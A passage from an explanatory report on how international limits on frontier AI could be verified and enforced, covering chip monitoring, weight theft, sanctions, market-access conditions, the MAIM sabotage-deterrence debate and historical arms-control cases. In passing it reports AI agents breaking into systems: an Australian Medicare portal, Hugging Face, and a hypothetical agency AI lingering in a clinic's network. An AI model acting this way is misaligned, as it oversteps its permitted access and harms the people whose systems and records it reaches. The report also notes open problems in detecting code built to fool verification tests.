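A chip could also report its location. A server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main weakness.

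### Step four: check what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't reveal whether they are running a permitted chatbot or training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping in which the data centre keeps a ledger of its work. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of it on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. If a cheat falsified 300 entries and inspectors repeated 1% of all entries, the chance of catching at least one false entry would be

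1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

This assumes that a repeated entry always exposes the lie. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that researchers still have to work out how to detect code and data designed to fool such tests.

Inspectors must also make sure that the ledger is complete. A site with 100,000 of these chips can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations a year. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ operations, the ledger would have to account for more than 99.9% of that capacity. To rule out a secret run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have to account for only a little over 60%.

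A simpler check is to restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections outside it. Such a group could serve customers but would be little use for a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without seeing any of the company's code.

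Baker and colleagues combine six methods so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The methods are security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Determined states could probably get around the first three until engineers have made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of their methods need years of research, although inspectors with enough access could often do the same job.

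Even fully developed verification technology would leave some doubt about whether states were complying, and governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws this lesson from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, where the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks. A first AI treaty might similarly cover only very large training runs, because those are the easiest to detect.

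### What counting chips would miss

These calculations all assume that reaching a given level of ability always takes the same amount of training. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed by two-thirds each year. Someone breaking the agreement with 5,000 hidden chips could therefore finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before starting.

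| When the cheat starts | Training time | Total wait from today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| After one year | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| After two years | 0.9 years | 2.9 years |
| After three years | 0.3 years | 3.3 years |

The eight-year delay shrinks to about three years if progress continues at that rate and the cheat can learn the new methods. A sudden discovery could shorten it further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations to about a seventh on its own.

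They would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or verification harder. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for inspectors to interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check such a rule but takes no position on where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden research. Drawing that line is a serious problem because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Inspectors would also learn less from interviews if AI agents did most of the research.

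Someone who steals a model does not need to train one. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 67 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. Satellites would not detect the theft, and the chip register would stay accurate. Scher and Thiergart propose strong security to stop weights from leaving a monitored data centre. Limiting the data centre's outgoing connection to one megabit a second would make the copying take about 46 days, giving guards far more time to notice. Neither measure helps with models whose weights developers have already published.

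Running a trained model also takes far less compute than creating it. A standard estimate is two operations per parameter for each token, so the 500-billion-parameter model needs 10¹² operations per token. At the speed assumed for training, the 5,000 hidden chips could produce two million tokens a second, enough to run 40,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but even at a tenth of that speed they could run 4,000 agents.

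Under the proposed ban, anyone could keep 16 chips unmonitored, enough to run about 13 agents at the lower speed. A scammer could use them to phone 13 pensioners at once, all day, without breaking the treaty. *Beyond Training* adds that many deployments, each too small to detect, could together use as much compute as one large one.

Catching the swindler by monitoring chips would require checking small machines and what people do on them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on the use of trained models would be more invasive than controls on training. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips, partly to keep it from concentrating information and power. That limit would keep inspectors out of the pensioner's private conversations with her AI assistant, but it would leave her bank and the police to deal with the swindler.

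## What can be done to a state or company that breaks the limits?

After inspectors or victims find a violation, someone has to make the violator stop. Inside a country, police and courts can do that. The US government was able to take two Anthropic models out of use within a day in June 2026 because the company was on its territory. No police force has authority over countries, so the pensioner's government would have to put pressure on a foreign developer itself or persuade the developer's government to act.

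### What one state owes another

In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. Britain did not have to prove that Albania had laid them. The court held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. It awarded Britain about £844,000, but the two governments did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

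Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps against harm that it knows about or should know about, but it does not have to guarantee that none occurs. A post on a Columbia Law School blog explains how international courts have recently applied this duty to the environment. The courts judge objectively how much care is enough, rather than leaving that to the state, and they consider scientific knowledge, international standards and the size of the risk.

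Whether the duty covers hacking is less certain. UN members have endorsed it for computer networks as a voluntary norm, and Britain has said that state practice does not yet support a binding rule. The German law professor Silja Vöneky relies on human rights law instead. She says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that states must protect the right to life as well as respect it, and so must reduce massive risks even if their probability is low or unclear.

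A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, including when they use AI. Government experts confirmed this for autonomous weapons in 2022, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). A private company's acts count as the state's only in limited circumstances, for example if the state directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI admitted its agents broke into a non-public Medicare portal belonging to the Australian government. Australia could not treat that break-in as an American attack just because OpenAI is American. It would have to show that the United States had failed to take reasonable care, which becomes easier to argue with each incident developers disclose.

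Space law protects victims much better. A 1972 treaty makes the state that launches a satellite pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million towards the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million three years later. No similar treaty covers AI. Vöneky points out that the law has not adequately settled whether the company, the state or both must pay when an AI model causes massive harm across a border.

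### Why the pensioner needs her government

Only states can bring cases at the ICJ, and only against other states. If an American agency's AI destroyed the records at the pensioner's clinic, her government could take up her claim, a practice called diplomatic protection. She would have to be its citizen, and would normally have to try the American courts first. She may not have to try them if she had no connection with the United States before its system harmed her. If the clinic belonged to the state, her government could also claim for its own loss without waiting for her to go through the American courts.

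International law lets her government decide whether to make the claim, and the government may drop the case in return for a trade deal. The law also doesn't clearly require the government to give her the money it recovers. The ICJ can hear the case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given it, so her government would probably have to negotiate with either country instead.

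Diplomatic protection doesn't help a person whose own interior ministry freezes her pension. Another state might complain under a human rights treaty, but it would have to be willing to damage its relations with her government for the sake of people who aren't its citizens.

An injured state can also take countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations to the responsible state until that state complies. Suppose the US government knew that a federal agency's AI was still inside the clinic's network and did nothing to stop it. The pensioner's government could suspend tax privileges it promised the United States by treaty. It must normally first ask the United States to comply and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force or violate basic human rights, and must end once the United States has stopped the violation and repaired the harm.

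Every state can legally take countermeasures, but powerful states can use them more effectively. A small country that suspends a trade promise may hurt its own exporters more than it hurts the United States. Estonia argued in 2019 that states should be able to take countermeasures on behalf of a friendly state that has suffered a cyberattack. France rejected this the same year, and the law remains unsettled.

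### Who can apply pressure, and who pays for it

Governments also use means that need no prior breach of international law, such as refusing to trade.

| Means | Who can use it | Speed | Cost to the user | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Mainly states whose banks and markets the target needs | Weeks to impose, often years to work | Lost trade and retaliation | The target's workers and customers |
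| Refusing chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other suppliers | Months or years | Lost sales, and a reason for the target to make its own chips | Hospitals and researchers in the target country |
| Joint market conditions | States with many customers between them | Months or years to agree | Losing the product if the developer refuses | Local users |
| Criminal prosecution | The state where the crime took effect or where the suspect lives | Years | Diplomatic retaliation | Usually few people |
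| Sabotage | States with skilled hackers or spies | Days, after long preparation | Retaliation | Everyone who relies on the same data centre |
| Force | States with long-range weapons | Hours | Possibly war | People nearby, and customers far away |

Sanctions have a mixed record. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 204 episodes and judged in 2007 that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third. The political scientist Robert Pape had re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, attributing most of the rest to force or other causes. An AI company might give in sooner than a dictator, because it needs banks, investors and foreign customers. But the pensioner's government can freeze only assets in her country, and the company may have none there.

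The United States is far better placed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that it commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. The details would be largely secret, but a vaguer public statement would warn rivals. These commitments would protect American systems, but they would protect other people only if they kept a dangerous model out of criminals' hands.

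Refusing to supply chips works best before a developer has them. A company that already had 30,000 could still finish a very large training run about three months after its supplier cut it off. Smuggling also weakens the measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Such a wide range suggests that even the strongest enforcer doesn't know how many chips get past it.

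Market access is the one form of pressure that countries without chips or developers can exert together. LaForge and Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members admit a developer to their combined markets only if it accepts independent audits and testing before deployment. These countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. In September, 22 leaders called for control of frontier AI, and by late October more than 30 had endorsed the call.

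The threat works only if the group accounts for enough of the developer's sales. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly sales, loses 50 cents of profit for each dollar of sales it gives up, and would have to spend $2 billion a year to meet the conditions. The developer would leave a country that accounts for 0.5% of its sales, losing only $125 million of profit, but would comply with a group that accounts for 30%, where leaving would lose it $7.5 billion. The group needs at least 8% of the developer's sales for the lost profit to match the $2 billion.

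Each member would still be tempted to let the developer back in to get the best models while its neighbours went without. The United States could also threaten members with tariffs, as it has over digital taxes. The conditions would have to cover unreleased research models too, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

A single country has made this work on a small scale. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. But those changes were cheap, and Italy is a large market inside the EU. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* notes that governments can also withhold energy, public data, purchasing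 contracts and subsidies, among other things, from a developer. A country where a data centre is planned has more to bargain with than the pensioner's country does.

Prosecutors could charge the man who stole her savings if they found him. The clinic's case would be harder to prosecute, because most hacking offences require a person to have intended the break-in, and the developer would say nobody did. A country can also suffer for making an arrest. In December 2018, Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Days later, China detained two Canadians and held them for more than 1,000 days, until her release. Few small countries would arrest the head of an AI company and risk the same response.

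### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a harsher form of enforcement between great powers, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage should deter each state from trying.

The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower everyone else, perhaps even by defeating their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully, so they would have strong reasons to stop it from building superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the activity most worth deterring is fully autonomous AI research, which they call "intelligence recursion".

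Attackers would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss where the limits lie, allow verification, and avoid protecting AI projects from attack in ways that look like preparation for a breakout.

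The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the mechanism differs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the nuclear case with a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* the damage if that fails and *I* the upfront cost. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If *π* is 90%, a prize worth more than about 12 justifies the attack. If *π* is 1%, the prize would have to be worth more than 10,000, so both sides wait.

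The paper argues that this logic fails in a race for AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The winner would be too dominant for anyone to strike back, and waiting would not make the loser safer. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals act before the project succeeds. That answers the objection only if rivals can detect the project in time and disable it without starting a war.

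#### Can rivals see the project in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether governments could detect a rival's AI breakthrough in time to respond. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors' models. A breakthrough might also happen too fast for a government to react, or come from one of many laboratories that spies were not watching closely.

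False alarms are as dangerous as missed projects. Suppose one of 100 large foreign projects is dangerous, and a spy agency flags a dangerous project 90% of the time but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average it would flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 4.95 harmless ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. A government that attacked after each alarm would mostly hit ordinary cloud services.

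MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a developer can automate its research gradually, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise limit. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. The example is fair but not very close, because an attack on a power grid is sudden and everyone can recognise it, while research is automated gradually. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, so a foreign spy agency may well do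 worse at detecting a rival's automated research.

#### Can they disable it?

The largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja say the centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. MIRI accepts that attackers could do damage but expects delay rather than failure. Developers save copies of a model during training and could restart from the last good one. Even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment machines, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

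Delays add up if the attackers can keep attacking. A project with two years of work left would take about four years if an attack every six months set it back by three months. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, think the threat would do little to deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state loses essentially the same thing whether it stops its own project or rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a racing state would at least have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods.

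*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals, but weak enough for rival states to look inside and sabotage the projects. If criminals could get in too, the weak security would leave the people they target, such as pensioners, worse off.

#### Will they stop short of war?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a state that feared for its sovereignty might risk nuclear war to stop a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier, but it also notes that an unrestrained race carries a rising risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja, defending MAIM, similarly say that much of the danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps would make it less chaotic.

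Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* roughly estimates the chance that MAIM would work, with China as the saboteur. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. The result would be 15% if each estimate were ten percentage points lower, and 39% if each were ten points higher. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but MAIM probably fails in all three cases.

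Some critics want to reduce the fear that drives the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that attacking it would gain little. Resilience would also help ordinary people who depend on the same systems.

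### When drones hit data centres

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran has shown that data centres can be attacked with military force. In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune (2026). *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict.

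The attacks took banking, payment and delivery services offline. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* says that millions of people in the Emirates could not pay for a taxi or check their bank balance. At the end of April, Amazon still expected the repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). The American military runs some of its work, including Claude, on Amazon's cloud, and an Iranian news agency gave this as the reason for striking Bahrain. Kahn could not establish whether the attacks had affected any military work.

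This case supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable, since drones disabled several for months. It also shows that an attack may harm people far away who rely on a data centre, for example to use their bank cards. Building data centres far from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, would save lives in an attack but would not prevent this disruption.

The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading, and each of the council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto approval. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition whose members agree on enforcement measures in advance. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but argues that governments worried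 enough to limit their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others.

Force can also make a project harder to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Within two weeks of the American bombing in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the programme's inspectors.

### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead; other estimates were lower. Within four weeks, UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then helped negotiate a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its stockpile. By June 2014, ships had removed the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

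Syria had not declared everything. Its forces dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. International investigators blamed the government. The United States fired 59 missiles at an air base three days after the attack, but a year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma. By then Russia had used its veto to end the investigators' mandate. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, almost eight years after Ghouta. Inspectors gained wider access only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. They then suspected there were more than 100 chemical weapons sites, compared with the 27 his government had declared.

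The threat of force helped to remove 1,300 tonnes of poison, which probably saved many lives. But enforcement protected Syrians only from chemical weapons. The UN estimates that more than 306,000 civilians were killed in the first ten years of the war, mostly by weapons that the convention does not cover.

### North Korea's nuclear weapons

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, they found evidence that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a special inspection and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

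The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and withdrew from the treaty in January 2003, claiming it needed to give only one more day's notice. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The country has since tested five more and may have around 50 warheads, despite much tougher sanctions from 2016. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

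Detection worked early in North Korea, but enforcement only delayed the bomb. The sanctions also hurt civilians. A report for the campaign Korea Peace Now estimated that delays and funding shortages in UN aid projects contributed to almost 4,000 deaths in 2018, mostly of young children. The estimate is uncertain, and the North Korean government shares the blame because of how it chose to spend its money, but the people who died had no say in the weapons programme.

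AI limits would in some ways be harder to enforce than those on Syria's chemical weapons or North Korea's nuclear programme. Sarin leaves traces in soil and blood, but a copied AI model leaves no such trace. Destroying the original model, unlike destroying a stock of sarin, can also leave working copies behind. Inspectors first suspected North Korea 14 years before its first nuclear test, whereas an AI developer may need only months to break the limits. Syria and North Korea were also poor and isolated, while the states most able to break an AI agreement can veto the Security Council's response.

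Two differences between AI and nuclear weapons make limits on AI easier to enforce. North Korea could mine its own uranium, but training the largest AI models still takes advanced chips from a few suppliers. Also, most leading AI developers are companies, so they need paying customers and rely on staff who can quit.

### What the pensioner's government could do

Her government, acting alone, could investigate the attack on her clinic, publish what it found and ask Washington to act. It could also take up her claim, charge a suspect or ban the developer's products. All of these steps except the ban are cheap, and a well-documented complaint would make it harder for the United States to say it did not know about the danger. None of these steps would be likely to work within the two months she waits for her operation.

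It could join other states in setting conditions for access to a large market, imposing sanctions or sharing investigators. Small states can also use the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, led a campaign for the Assembly to ask the ICJ what states owe one another over climate change. The Assembly agreed in March 2023, and the court gave its opinion in July 2025. The opinion is not binding, but it confirmed that courts can judge objectively whether a state has taken enough care. A similar opinion on AI could settle whether a state's duty of care covers a developer whose agents break into foreign computers.

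Her government could not withhold advanced chips from anyone, because it makes none. Nor could it credibly threaten to sabotage or bomb a data centre in California or China, and an attempt would put her in far more danger than the agent did. If the great powers made such threats to each other, her government would have little influence over them, even if one of the targets held her bank's records.
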